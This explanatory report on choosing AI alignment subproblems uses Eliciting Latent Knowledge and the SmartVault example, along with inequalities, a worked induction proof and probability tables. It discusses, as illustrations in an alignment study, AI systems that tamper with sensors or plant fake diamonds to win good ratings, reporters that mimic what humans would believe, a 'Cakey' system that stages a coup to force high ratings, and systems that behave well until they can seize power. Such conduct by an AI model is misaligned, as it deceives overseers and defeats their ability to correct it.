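# Choosing alignment subproblems by tractability and importance

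## What is being chosen, and the example used throughout

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its overseers want. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave nearly that definition on the podcast AXRP (2021). His stock example of failure was a system whose goal is a world with a lot of paperclips, while people want human flourishing. Because the definition only requires the system to try, an aligned system can still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect, which more knowledge or skill would fix. More skill makes a misaligned system worse, however, because the system applies it to something nobody asked for.

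Alignment is too broad to work on directly, so researchers split it into subproblems. A subproblem here is a narrower problem whose solution would be part of a solution to alignment, or a step towards one. Some researchers work on how to make sense of human values, which are complicated and often inconsistent. Others study the incentives of powerful optimisers, corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it), or the theory of rational decisions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) say they deliberately set all of these topics aside. They think it is much harder to solve such a problem, or even to predict what a solution should look like, before a concrete situation needs one.

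The choice of subproblem matters. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written for people choosing a career, suggests that the choice of problem area may affect a person's impact more than anything else. That claim is about whole fields, such as solar energy or health in developing countries, and the spread within a single field could well be smaller. But few people work on alignment full time, and they may not have long. Christiano and colleagues worry that there will be only a short interval between when experiments on the relevant kind of AI become straightforward and when the world urgently needs the results. A researcher who spends three years on a problem that is hopeless, or that turns out not to matter, loses time that could have gone to a better one.

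A common framework compares problems by importance (how much better things would go if someone solved the problem), tractability (how much progress one can expect from a given increase in effort) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already receives). According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 to guide the research of GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in 2014. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* describes the framework as informal, with the rule that more of each is better, other things equal. Tractability is the hardest of the three to define. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines it as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

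The most important alignment subproblems are often the ones nobody knows how to approach. One response is to look for an implied target, meaning a goal that a solution to the harder problem would achieve automatically or with little extra work, and to pursue that goal directly in the hope that it is easier. In this report, truthful reporting means that a model answers questions with what it knows, including when people cannot check the answer. It looks like an implied target because a system trying to do what its overseers want would presumably tell them what it knew when they asked.

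### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from Christiano and colleagues. A diamond is kept in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators (moving parts that a controller can operate). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to use the actuators to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them.

The system chooses its actions by search. Its predictor is a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate samples of this predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly. This design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions themselves,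 and the good ones may be far too complicated to follow.

Different action sequences can produce the same footage and so earn the same rating. Some keep the diamond safe, while others let it be stolen and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for lay readers, has the thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. According to the post, training selected the AI for good ratings, which the photograph produces, so the thief has not outwitted it.

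The obvious fix is more cameras or more attentive people. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may stop working once the plans are sophisticated enough. They also see something unstable in a setup where the owner keeps buying sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

They propose to use information the predictor already has. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone is about to tamper with the camera, then its internal computation must represent the tampering somewhere. The difficulty is getting that information out in a form people can use.

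Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows. In the version that interests ARC most, the training method must work however training shapes the model internally. The trained model must also do its original job about as well and as fast as before. Otherwise, people would be tempted to deploy a faster model that doesn't report what it knows. And when someone asks it a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than another.

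### Two reporters that agree wherever anyone can check

The natural first attempt is to add a reporter to the predictor. A reporter is an extra output, or second "head", that answers questions in plain language and shares all the computation the predictor uses to determine what is happening. Researchers train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering is blatant. They reward the reporter for matching people's answers, and hope it will still answer correctly when a strong AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow what is happening.

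Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. Suppose the predictor stores what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in categories like "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and picks the category that matches. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the action sequence, and gives that as its answer without using the predictor's picture.

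Now ask both of them, "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | Can a person tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera | Yes | No | No |
| The diamond goes, and the camera shows a flawless image of it | No | No | Yes |

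Training can only use rows like the first three. Let $a$ be the actions, $v$ the footage, and $s$ everything the predictor works out while predicting $v$. The direct translator computes some function $D(s)$, and the human simulator computes $H(a,v)$, the conclusion a person would draw from the evidence. People write the training labels after looking at $a$ and $v$, so each label is $H(a,v)$. If people label every training case correctly, $D(s) = H(a,v)$ throughout the data, and both reporters get a perfect score. They differ only in cases like the last row, where nobody can write a reliable label.

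Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator. At first impression, they find it plausible that translation is more natural for a network to learn, because the predictor has already modelled the scene. But labelling errors favour the human simulator. If the labellers get even one training case wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator, whose correct answer is marked wrong. There are proposed remedies, but also counterexamples to them.

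*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal diagrams and gives "cannot check" a more exact meaning. It divides the facts about a situation into observable ones, which a given party can access directly when making a decision, and latent ones, which that party can at best infer. In its running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can reward the AI for getting the temperature right, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so no reward they design can depend directly on whether the sun was out.

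A fact is latent only relative to somebody. Astronomers had inferred the position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. For ELK, what counts is whether the fact is latent for the people asking. The AI may have instruments they lack, or it may just read the same data better: Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone whose operator receives its entire laser-scanner feed and can make nothing of it. (They also prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even when the feedback is perfect.)

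### True answers and honest answers

It is tempting to describe the direct translator as the reporter that gives true answers. That is slightly wrong. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, keep three properties apart:

- A system is *truthful* if whatever it states is true.
- It is *honest* if whatever it states, it believes.
- It is *undeluded* if whatever it believes is true.

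A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, since an honest system with a false belief will report that belief. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor wrongly concludes that a thief has taken the diamond, while the diamond is still on its pedestal and the footage shows it there. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "No", which is honest but false. The human simulator answers "Yes", which happens to be true but is not based on what the predictor concluded.

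ELK requires honesty in this sense, and so does "truthful reporting" as used here, despite its name. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard for holding AI systems to account, because an outsider can test a statement against the world without deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that rewarding both honesty and convenient falsehoods would encourage systems that sincerely believe the falsehoods. These are good reasons for a regulator, but they help less in the vault, where the problem is that no outsider can test the statement against the world.

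Checking whether a model is honest requires some knowledge of what it believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, where a system states something it "believes" to be false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood that it takes to be true. It adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Benchmarks do report honesty scores, but these need not follow accuracy. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of language models for Dutch government use, more factual models tended to score slightly higher on honesty, yet GPT-5 ranked first on factuality and last on honesty. Benchmark scores don't measure a model's beliefs, so this is weak evidence about honesty in the strict sense, but it is some reason not to use accuracy as a stand-in for honesty.

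### The narrow version

Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to what they call the narrow version of ELK, which covers only plain questions about the world with unambiguous answers. This avoids most of the philosophical questions, such as what knowledge is and when a diamond is still the same diamond. A case counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, its answer is clearly wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong.

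"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "knows." It considers the best sign that a model knows about an event to be that the model correctly predicts the event's observable consequences while denying that it happened. The narrow version of the problem covers clear cases, such as a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, and ignores unclear ones, such as the diamond's atoms being replaced with other carbon atoms one at a time over many years. The reporter also doesn't have to teach people anything. If its overseers believed that bad air causes flu, it wouldn't have to explain viruses to them. The paper says there is a good chance that even this limited reporting would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

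### How large a piece to take on

Even the full version of ELK is much narrower than alignment as a whole, as Christiano and colleagues note. Evans and colleagues similarly call truthfulness "a clearer and narrower objective than alignment". Yet in *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the ELK work, the Alignment Research Center presents ELK as central to alignment and suspects that it may contain most of the real difficulty. If so, a researcher who chooses truthful reporting gets a more precise question, but not necessarily an easier one.

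ELK can be narrowed further. *Ontology identification* is the special case in which the predictor reasons with a tidy probabilistic model of the world that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the only challenge is to find the correspondence. The AI may think in atoms where people think in solid objects or, more worryingly, in terms that match no human abstraction at all. The ELK report left open whether this piece made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty at the time. An even smaller subproblem is to build a reporter that answers one fixed question, such as where the diamond is. A trusted answer to that question might help because one could then train a general reporter that has to agree with it.

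Dividing a problem into subproblems can leave the hard part out of all of them. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen when research assumes one half of ELK is solved in order to concentrate on the other half, so they are sceptical of that approach.

The researcher in this example can work on alignment as a whole, which is what people ultimately need but offers the fewest places to start. They can work on truthful reporting, on the assumption that it is easier than alignment and worth having even if the rest is unsolved. Or they can work on ontology identification or the single-question reporter, and accept that complete success might solve only a twentieth of ELK.

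## Working out which problem implies which

The usual argument for working on truthful reporting instead of alignment is that anyone who solved alignment could get truthful reporting with little extra work, so truthful reporting can't be the harder problem. The argument is correct, but people often draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

### What an implication shows

Let $H$ be the harder problem, such as alignment, and let $T$ be the implied target, such as truthful reporting. Write $C_H$ and $C_T$ for the least effort that would solve each, in researcher-years. Suppose that someone with a solution to $H$ could turn it into a solution to $T$ with an extra effort of $c$, the conversion cost. Solving $H$ and converting the result is then one way to solve $T$, and the cheapest way can't cost more than that:

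$$C_T \le C_H + c$$

Nobody knows these costs beforehand, so the researcher needs a version with probabilities. If $H$ takes at most $b - c$, then $T$ takes at most $b$. So for any budget $b$:

$$P(C_T \le b) \ge P(C_H \le b - c)$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that 100 researcher-years would be enough to solve alignment, and that converting the solution into one for truthful reporting would take another 5. The researcher must then think there is at least a 10% chance that 105 researcher-years would be enough for truthful reporting. If their estimate was 4%, they have to raise it, lower the 10%, or conclude that the conversion would take more than 5 researcher-years.

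The conversion might also fail. If it works with probability $q$ once somebody has solved $H$ within the budget, the right-hand side shrinks to $q \cdot P(C_H \le b - c)$. This matters most for long chains of implications, where the conversion costs add up and the probabilities multiply. If three independent links each hold with probability 80%, the whole chain holds with probability of about 51%.

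Lower bounds on effort carry over in the other direction, from $T$ to $H$. If $T$ takes at least effort $L$, then $H$ takes at least $L - c$, so a proof that some approach to the target can't work is also evidence about the harder problem. For example, Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system. If developers could make any aligned system honest without a new kind of feedback, then feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an aligned system either.

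The inequality still holds if $T$ and $H$ are equally hard, so it does not show that $T$ is much easier. It also does not show that $T$ is worth having by itself. For example, a solution to alignment would also give us a system that tries to tell people the right time when they ask. That system is an implied target, and converting the solution into it would take very little work, but it is useless to an alignment researcher.

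### When the target contains the whole difficulty

Computer scientists call a problem NP-complete if it belongs to a large class of problems called NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. By analogy, a subproblem is *alignment-complete* if solving it requires solving the hard core of alignment. Such a subproblem may look small, but choosing it doesn't let a researcher avoid the hard core.

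A second inequality makes this more exact. Suppose researchers could also extend a solution to $T$ into a solution to $H$ with a further effort of $d$. By the same reasoning as before, $C_H \le C_T + d$, or:

$$C_H - C_T \le d$$

The left side is the effort a researcher saves by aiming at $T$ instead of $H$. The right side is the work still to do after solving $T$. The saving therefore can't be larger than the remaining work. If truthful reporting is far easier than alignment, for example, solving it must leave much of alignment still to do.

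Christiano and colleagues come close to this tension when they call ELK much narrower than alignment but suspect that it contains most of the difficulty. Both can be true if "narrower" describes how much the problem statement covers, not how much work the problem takes. An alignment-complete problem that is narrower in this sense can still be a good choice. $C_T$ measures the work required by the easiest route, which researchers don't automatically find, and starting from a precise question may bring them closer to it.

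### When the stronger problem is easier

The mathematician George Pólya described a different way in which the weaker problem can be the wrong one to attack. He called it the inventor's paradox: a more ambitious plan may have a better chance of success. A sum of fractions shows how this can happen. Let

$$S_n = 1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

and try to prove that $S_n$ stays below 2 however large $n$ gets. The natural method is induction: check the claim for $n = 1$, then show that if it holds for $n$, it also holds for $n + 1$. The first step is fine, since $S_1 = 1$. For the second, assume $S_n < 2$ and add the next term:

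$$S_{n+1} = S_n + \frac{1}{(n+1)^2} < 2 + \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}$$

This bound is slightly above 2, so the proof fails. If we assume only that $S_n$ is below 2, it could be so close to 2 that adding the next term pushes it over.

Now try to prove something stronger, that $S_n \le 2 - \frac{1}{n}$. For $n = 1$ both sides equal 1. For the second step, assume the claim for $n$ and add the next term:

$$S_{n+1} \le 2 - \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}$$

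The right side has to be at most $2 - \frac{1}{n+1}$. That is the case if

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)^2} \le \frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

which is true because $n$ is smaller than $n + 1$. The stronger claim therefore holds for every $n$. Since $\frac{1}{n}$ is positive, it follows at once that the sum is always below 2.

All of this is consistent with the inequality $C_T \le C_H + c$. Proving "below 2" takes at most one line more than proving the stronger bound, and here the easy way to prove the weaker claim is to prove the stronger one first. It is a mistake to attack the weaker claim directly because it is weaker. In an induction, one may assume the claim at one step to prove it at the next, so a stronger claim requires proving more but also lets one assume more.

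Some alignment proposals have the same structure. In iterated amplification, a person works with copies of the current AI system to train the next one, then repeats the process with the new system. Christiano and colleagues say that in such schemes they rely on alignment as "an inductive invariant", a property each system must have so that the next one can have it too. Suppose a researcher weakens the property to "never says anything false". An assistant with that property may stay silent about a flaw in its successor, or mention only facts that make the successor look good. The step to the next system could then fail, much as the step from $S_n$ to $S_{n+1}$ did.

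Christiano and colleagues make another bet on the stronger problem by preferring worst-case solutions. A method that works however training shapes the model would also work on the models people actually train, so solving the worst-case problem would solve the practical one. They judge, without proof, that a worst-case method might still be easier to design, if one exists. They can test ideas quickly on greatly simplified examples instead of waiting for messy experiments, and the higher standard narrows the search.

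### Truthfulness as a narrower target

*Truthful AI*, the 2021 paper that separated truthfulness from honesty, also argues for truthfulness as a research target. Evans and colleagues point out that people broadly agree on what it means for a statement to be true, although they put a question mark beside this claim in their summary. Alignment researchers, by contrast, had not settled on a standard definition of alignment after five years of technical work. A simple tool can also be truthful without having anything like intentions, which a system needs in order to be aligned in the sense used here.

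They also argue that statements are easier to monitor than actions. People can't learn new languages quickly, so a system that communicates with them has to use an existing one. Simple software can then collect the system's statements and sort them by topic, other models can check some of them against sources such as Wikipedia, and paid workers can rate statements that need little context. By contrast, a system that runs a city's power grid or steers a swarm of drones can act in ways that make sense to no one, and checking its actions often takes a second sophisticated system.

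Evans and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring wouldn't reliably establish whether a system is truthful, though it would catch many severe violations. It works best on statements that people can check, and in the SmartVault the cases that matter are ones they can't. So the monitoring argument supports truthfulness as a public standard more strongly than it supports the claim that truthful reporting is an easier research problem.

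The paper also argues that alignment and truthfulness each help with the other, though it warns that these ideas are particularly speculative. At first sight, neither implies the other. An AI system aligned with a person who wants to deceive others would lie on that person's behalf. A system could also be truthful but misaligned. For example, one built to maximise its owner's bank balance without stating falsehoods could still empty other people's accounts.

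But these examples concern properties of a single system, while an implied target concerns what people can build. Someone who can align a system with *any* person can choose a person who values the truth, and so get a system that intends to be truthful. The first example therefore doesn't undermine the argument that solving alignment would also solve truthfulness. It does show that the argument needs a fairly general solution to alignment, since a method that worked only for some kinds of system, or only for some overseers, would help less.

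In the other direction, Evans and colleagues suggest asking a truthful system which action its owner would most prefer, if the owner could see the result and think about it for a long time. Developers could then train another system to carry out the answers. The system might be unable to answer such vague questions, but it might still be able to describe the likely consequences of its actions and leave people to judge them. People could also ask whether there is any situation in which it would knowingly do something they would disapprove of if they knew the relevant facts. This would help against a system that behaves well only until it can seize power, provided the system can examine itself well enough to know the answer.

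The meaning of "truthfulness" shifts slightly during this exchange. The paper proposes that AI developers should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. As a step towards alignment, Evans and colleagues call a guarantee of truthfulness too weak, because a system that refuses to answer any question would pass, and also too strong, because a system could fail for getting one unimportant detail wrong in a very useful answer. They suggest instead a system that does its best to give truthful *and informative* answers, or one that shares everything it knows about a situation. That is also closer to what a solution to alignment would provide, because an aligned system can make mistakes but doesn't withhold what its overseers want to know.

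### The comparison with diamonds

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that truthfulness is narrower in any way that matters. He considers a different goal, an AI system that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamonds. This goal should be easy to specify, because a diamond is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, but Soares thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build a highly capable system that reliably pursues it. He expects that a system trained on diamond-making tasks would make diamond-like things during training, then do something else once its abilities suddenly generalise far beyond that training.

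Soares argues that truth is a harder concept to aim a system at than diamond. To judge whether a system is telling its operators the truth, one has to consider how it communicates with them and what they believe as a result. One also has to decide what it may honestly leave out, and which ways of translating its foreign concepts into human ones would be manipulative. Anyone who could direct a system at truth could therefore presumably direct it at diamonds too. In his view, the truthfulness proposal contains the whole diamond problem, and after solving it people would still have to make the system corrigible.

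The claim is that solving truthfulness implies solving diamonds, so by the same inequality, truthfulness takes at least as much work as diamonds, minus the work of converting the method. The claim rests on a comparison of how complicated the two concepts are, so truth could still have some special feature that makes it easier to aim at despite its complexity. Soares acknowledges this and says he has not seen Owen Cotton-Barratt, a lead author on *Truthful AI*, propose such a feature except when Soares pressed him in person.

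ELK does offer a candidate. Training already pushes the predictor to model what is happening in the vault, so the reporter only has to read it out. Ordinary training doesn't push a system to pursue diamonds in the same way. Getting the reporter to translate what the predictor knows, instead of simulating what a human would answer, is still unsolved, but it is a different problem from giving a powerful system a goal.

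The comparison therefore holds only in part for ELK. A reporter that answers every plain question honestly also answers "Is this a diamond?", so people could use it to reward a second system for each real diamond it makes. That would solve the problem of specifying the goal, but not of getting the second system to keep pursuing it. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their own hopes for ELK, saying that a system trained on a perfectly good reward may behave well in training and catastrophically once deployed.

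The objection is to a claim that *Truthful AI* doesn't make. Evans and colleagues say explicitly that truthfulness won't sidestep the difficulties alignment researchers have identified, and they expect anyone who tries to keep very capable systems truthful to meet many of the same ones. Unlike Soares, they see this overlap as a reason for optimism, since progress on either problem should help with the other. Soares thinks that most of the field's work doesn't address the part of the alignment problem he expects to be fatal, so there would be little progress to share.

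A researcher who can state the hard core of alignment clearly, as Soares thinks he can, has a good reason to work on it directly. Others may spend years on a misreading of it, and could do better working on a clearer neighbouring problem and returning now and then to see whether the core has become clearer.

### What ELK leaves out

Christiano and colleagues narrow the problem in a different way, by setting topics of alignment theory aside. The full list has seven:

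- the complexity and incoherence of human values
- the incentives of powerful optimisers
- the meaning of "agency" and "corrigibility"
- milder forms of optimisation, and Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it)
- the design of a philosophically competent reasoner
- counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) and decision theory
- the definition of "honesty", and of what it means to understand what a model is doing

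This list is the best reason to think that ELK might be easier than alignment. If alignment needs solutions to these seven problems and ELK doesn't, then $d$, the work that remains after solving ELK, could be large, and so could the saving. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that most of the difficulty is in ELK, which would make both small. Soares warns that a truthful system would still need corrigibility "on pain of extinction", which implies a larger $d$.

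Some of the seven will probably come back, as Christiano and colleagues expect, though they don't say which. Counterfactuals are a likely case, because people who use the answers to choose between two actions are asking about two futures, at least one of which will never happen. The definition of honesty could return as well. One of the approaches to ELK that most excites the team is to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent with each other, in the hope that the reason is different for a direct translator than for a human simulator. That requires an account of what a reason is, and they say they don't have a good one. They expect to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers have worked on for years, but with the advantage of two concrete reporters to tell apart.

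### Mapping the relations

Christiano has also proposed restricting alignment to situations where no small number of decisions matters much, which he calls *low-stakes alignment*. In these situations, people care only about how a system behaves on average, over a period long enough to notice mistakes, collect new data and retrain. An AI system that suggests corrections to routine documents roughly fits this description. The SmartVault does not, because one successful theft loses the diamond for good.

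Low-stakes alignment removes the danger of one disastrous decision but keeps the problem of hidden facts. When the stakes are low, people mainly need a training signal that rewards the right behaviour, since retraining can correct a system that drifts away from it. But retraining can't correct mistakes that nobody can see. For example, a system might guard a thousand vaults with a cheap stone in each. No single theft matters, but if the system replaces stolen stones with convincing fakes, it gets a good rating every time, and further training reinforces this.

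The table shows how alignment, truthful reporting, ontology identification and low-stakes alignment are related. "Argued" means someone can outline the conversion, and "hoped for" means an important step is missing.

| A solution to... | would give a solution to... | Status | Basis, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Truthful reporting | Argued | Align the system with someone who wants the truth; it may still be unable to express what it knows |
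| Truthful reporting | Alignment | Hoped for | Someone must turn honest answers into good goals, and get a system to keep to them |
| Truthful reporting | Ontology identification | Argued | Special case |
| Ontology identification | Truthful reporting | Hoped for | Predictors that learn or optimise internally remain |
| Alignment | Low-stakes alignment | Argued | Special case |
| Low-stakes alignment | Alignment | Hoped for | Single disastrous decisions remain |
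| Truthful reporting | Low-stakes alignment | Hoped for | Someone must build a good training signal from honest answers |
| Low-stakes alignment | Truthful reporting | Argued in part | Honest answers on average, but no protection against one disastrous lie |

The two special cases follow from the definitions, so a solution to the broader problem applies to the narrower one without extra work. In the other direction, it is only a hope that solving a narrower problem would lead to a solution to a broader one. Christiano and colleagues say their idea for getting from ELK to a good training signal is rough and likely to change. For predictors that learn internally, they also have only a rough hope, which is to apply ELK again to whatever is doing the learning. They doubt that anyone can cleanly separate those predictors from ontology identification, since they think of the two as kinds of counterexample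 more than as distinct problems.

The first row is less secure than it looks. An aligned system would want to tell its overseers what it knew, but it may not be very good at examining itself, and if it thinks in terms that match no human concept, it still has to find a translation. The conversion could then include much of the work of solving ELK. If it takes as much work as solving truthful reporting from scratch, $c$ equals $C_T$ and the first inequality becomes $C_T \le C_H + C_T$, which is always true and therefore uninformative.

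Some closely related problems also go by different names. The *pointers problem* is to find what in the environment, or in another model of the world, corresponds to the hidden variables in an agent's own model. Christiano and colleagues regard it as essentially the same as ontology identification. They call *model splintering*, the problem of carrying a reward function over from one model of the world to another, "the other half" of ontology identification, because it starts from a partial translation and deals with the unclear cases that narrow ELK ignores. If two problems are equivalent, a method or counterexample for one also applies to the other, so it is worth looking for related problems before starting work.

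### Checking a claimed implication

Before relying on an implication, a researcher can run the following checks.

1. Write the conversion out as a list of steps, starting on the day after somebody solves the harder problem. A step such as "then ask it what we would want" needs its own cost and its own chance of failure. If nobody can say how a step would work, the implication is a hope.

2. Keep the standard the same on both sides. An alignment method that merely happens to work on the models of its day would give truthful reporting for those models, but it would not meet ARC's worst-case standard for ELK.

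3. Ask whether *every* solution to the harder problem would do. People might, for example, stay safe by building only systems whose work they can break down into pieces they understand, or by avoiding systems that choose incomprehensible plans. That could count as success at alignment for those systems. It would give no method for questioning a SmartVault.

4. Look for a worthless solution to the target. Silence satisfies a ban on false statements, and a reporter attached to a predictor that knows very little can be perfectly honest. If something useless meets the definition, the definition needs another condition, and the researcher then has to check whether the harder problem still implies the amended target.

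5. Estimate the implication in the opposite direction as well. If the target would nearly solve the harder problem, expect it to be nearly as hard. If it would leave most of the work undone, the saving may be real, but the target needs some value of its own.

6. Try a stronger version of the target for a few days before settling on the weaker one. In the sum of fractions, the sign that a stronger claim was necessary came at a definite point, where the assumption was too weak to carry the next step. If attempts at a subproblem keep failing because the previous stage guarantees too little, strengthen that guarantee before narrowing the problem further.

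## Judging how much a solution would be worth

Getting AI systems to report truthfully might not be worth much, even if it is easier than aligning them. A solution's value depends on which other problems must also be solved for it to help, and on how well things would have gone without it.

### Parts that must all succeed, and parts that can replace each other

Suppose a good outcome depends on three problems. Researchers have a 0.8 chance of solving A in time, a 0.5 chance of solving B and a 0.1 chance of solving C. The numbers are invented, and the three chances are independent. If a good outcome requires all three solutions, its chance is

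$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.04$$

If any one solution is enough, things go wrong only when all three attempts fail, so the chance of a good outcome is

$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.91$$

Now let somebody raise the chance of solving one problem by ten percentage points.

| Ten points more on | Gain if success requires all three | Gain if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.8 to 0.9) | 0.005 | 0.045 |
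| B (0.5 to 0.6) | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| C (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Raising the chance of solving a problem helps only when that problem decides the outcome. If success requires solving all three, C decides the outcome only when A and B are both solved (probability 0.4), and A decides it only when B and C are both solved (probability 0.05). If solving any one is enough, a problem decides the outcome when the other two are not solved, which favours A.

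So C can be the most or the least valuable problem to work on, although nothing about C itself has changed. The table doesn't show how much effort a ten-point gain would take, and it may take far more on C than on A. The probabilities 0.04 and 0.91 are also correct only if the three problems are independent. If all three are hard for the same reason, attempts to solve them will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of solving all three is higher than 0.04 and the chance of solving at least one is lower than 0.91.

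Truthful reporting is a mixture of the two cases. It is a required part of some plans for alignment, and other plans do without it. Let $r$ be the chance that the rest of such a plan works once somebody has solved truthful reporting, and let $o$ be the chance that things go well by some other route. If these are independent, a solution raises the chance of a good outcome from $o$ to $o + (1-o)r$, so the gain is

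$$r(1 - o)$$

A solution is worth 30 percentage points if $r = 0.5$ and $o = 0.4$, but only two if $r = 0.1$ and $o = 0.8$. So anyone who calls truthful reporting important is making a claim about both $r$ and $o$.

### From honest answers to a reward worth maximising

Christiano and colleagues divide alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means finding a reward that people would be happy for an AI system to maximise. Inner alignment means getting a system that really pursues that reward, rather than one that just behaves well during training. They believe that a worst-case solution to ELK, combined with three other ideas, could solve outer alignment completely.

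They illustrate this with a system called Cakey. Its developers train it by rating its cakes from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is intelligent enough, it stages a coup and installs a surveillance state that forces people to rate every cake 10. The plan is to obtain the knowledge that would have made Cakey so capable without ever training a system to maximise cake ratings. It has four steps:

1. **Search for instructions.** *Imitative generalisation* is a proposed method that searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. Here developers would use it to find instructions that let a person bake cakes as good as Cakey's. The person has help from AI assistants trained by amplification.
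2. **Translate them.** The best instructions might amount to "run this physics simulation", which makes good predictions but doesn't mention people. ELK would connect the simulation to things people care about, such as whether anyone in it is alive.
3. **Score predicted futures.** The assisted person scores possible futures by a rule such as: keep people safe, keep options open and leave the final decisions to people in the future. This idea is called *indirect normativity*, because it defines a good outcome by a process for finding one.
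4. **Train on the scores.** Developers train a reward model to reproduce the person's scores, and use it to train a new system, which Christiano and colleagues call "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

They think the same recipe would work for any reward based on consequences, with something else in place of cakes.

The plan is still rough, and Christiano and colleagues see many possible problems in every step. They consider imitative generalisation more speculative than amplification or debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. But after exploring many of the more obvious hard cases, they believe much of the plan's difficulty is in step 2.

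If this is right, ELK resembles C in the example, and extra progress on it is worth more than extra progress on the other steps. Its value still depends on those steps. If each of the other three has a 0.8 chance of working, $r$ is about 0.51, but it falls to about 0.13 if each has a 0.5 chance. Which figure is closer depends mostly on how much one trusts steps that exist only as sketches.

### Whether narrow answers are enough

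In step 3, a person might want to ask, "How good is this future?" The narrow version of ELK only deals with plain facts, so it doesn't cover that question. Christiano and colleagues think plain facts may be enough, because people can work out later what the best future looks like, provided AI systems keep them safe in the meantime. Safety is also easy to recognise when things are going well. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the reporter doesn't need to get borderline cases right.

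The reporter does have to help people find out *why* everyone looks safe on camera. The ordinary explanation is that they are living normal lives and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a moving picture, or the figures could be automata, actors trained to look happy, or people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. The reporter only has to avoid confirming the ordinary explanation when it is false.

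Christiano and colleagues then turn these answers into a score through a chain of delegation. You compare possible versions of yourself one day from now and choose the one you would rather leave decisions to. For example, you might prefer a version who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and so on for many steps. The AI system takes the action that it predicts the last version in the chain would like best.

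The verdict comes from someone who has had time to learn the relevant concepts, so nobody in the chain has to judge a distant future without preparation. The system mainly has to keep people safe and gain resources that will be useful whatever they decide, which doesn't require predicting their verdict in detail.

The proposal depends on several assumptions that Christiano and colleagues list. It must be relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI system carries out complicated plans to gain influence. People must accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide what is good. The system and the people in the chain must also be able to reason sensibly about their situation. The safety assumption is the most vulnerable, since protecting people could seriously handicap a system that competes with systems that don't protect them.

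Subtle manipulation is a further problem. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants a world full of paperclips shows you a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You are safe and well fed throughout, and a narrow reporter could answer every question honestly without revealing that anything was wrong.

The proposed remedy is to consider many versions of you who saw different advertisements, all of which looked equally harmless beforehand. If only one version ends up loving paperclips, the system should distrust that one. To do this, the system must work out what would have happened if other people had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after somebody solves narrow ELK.

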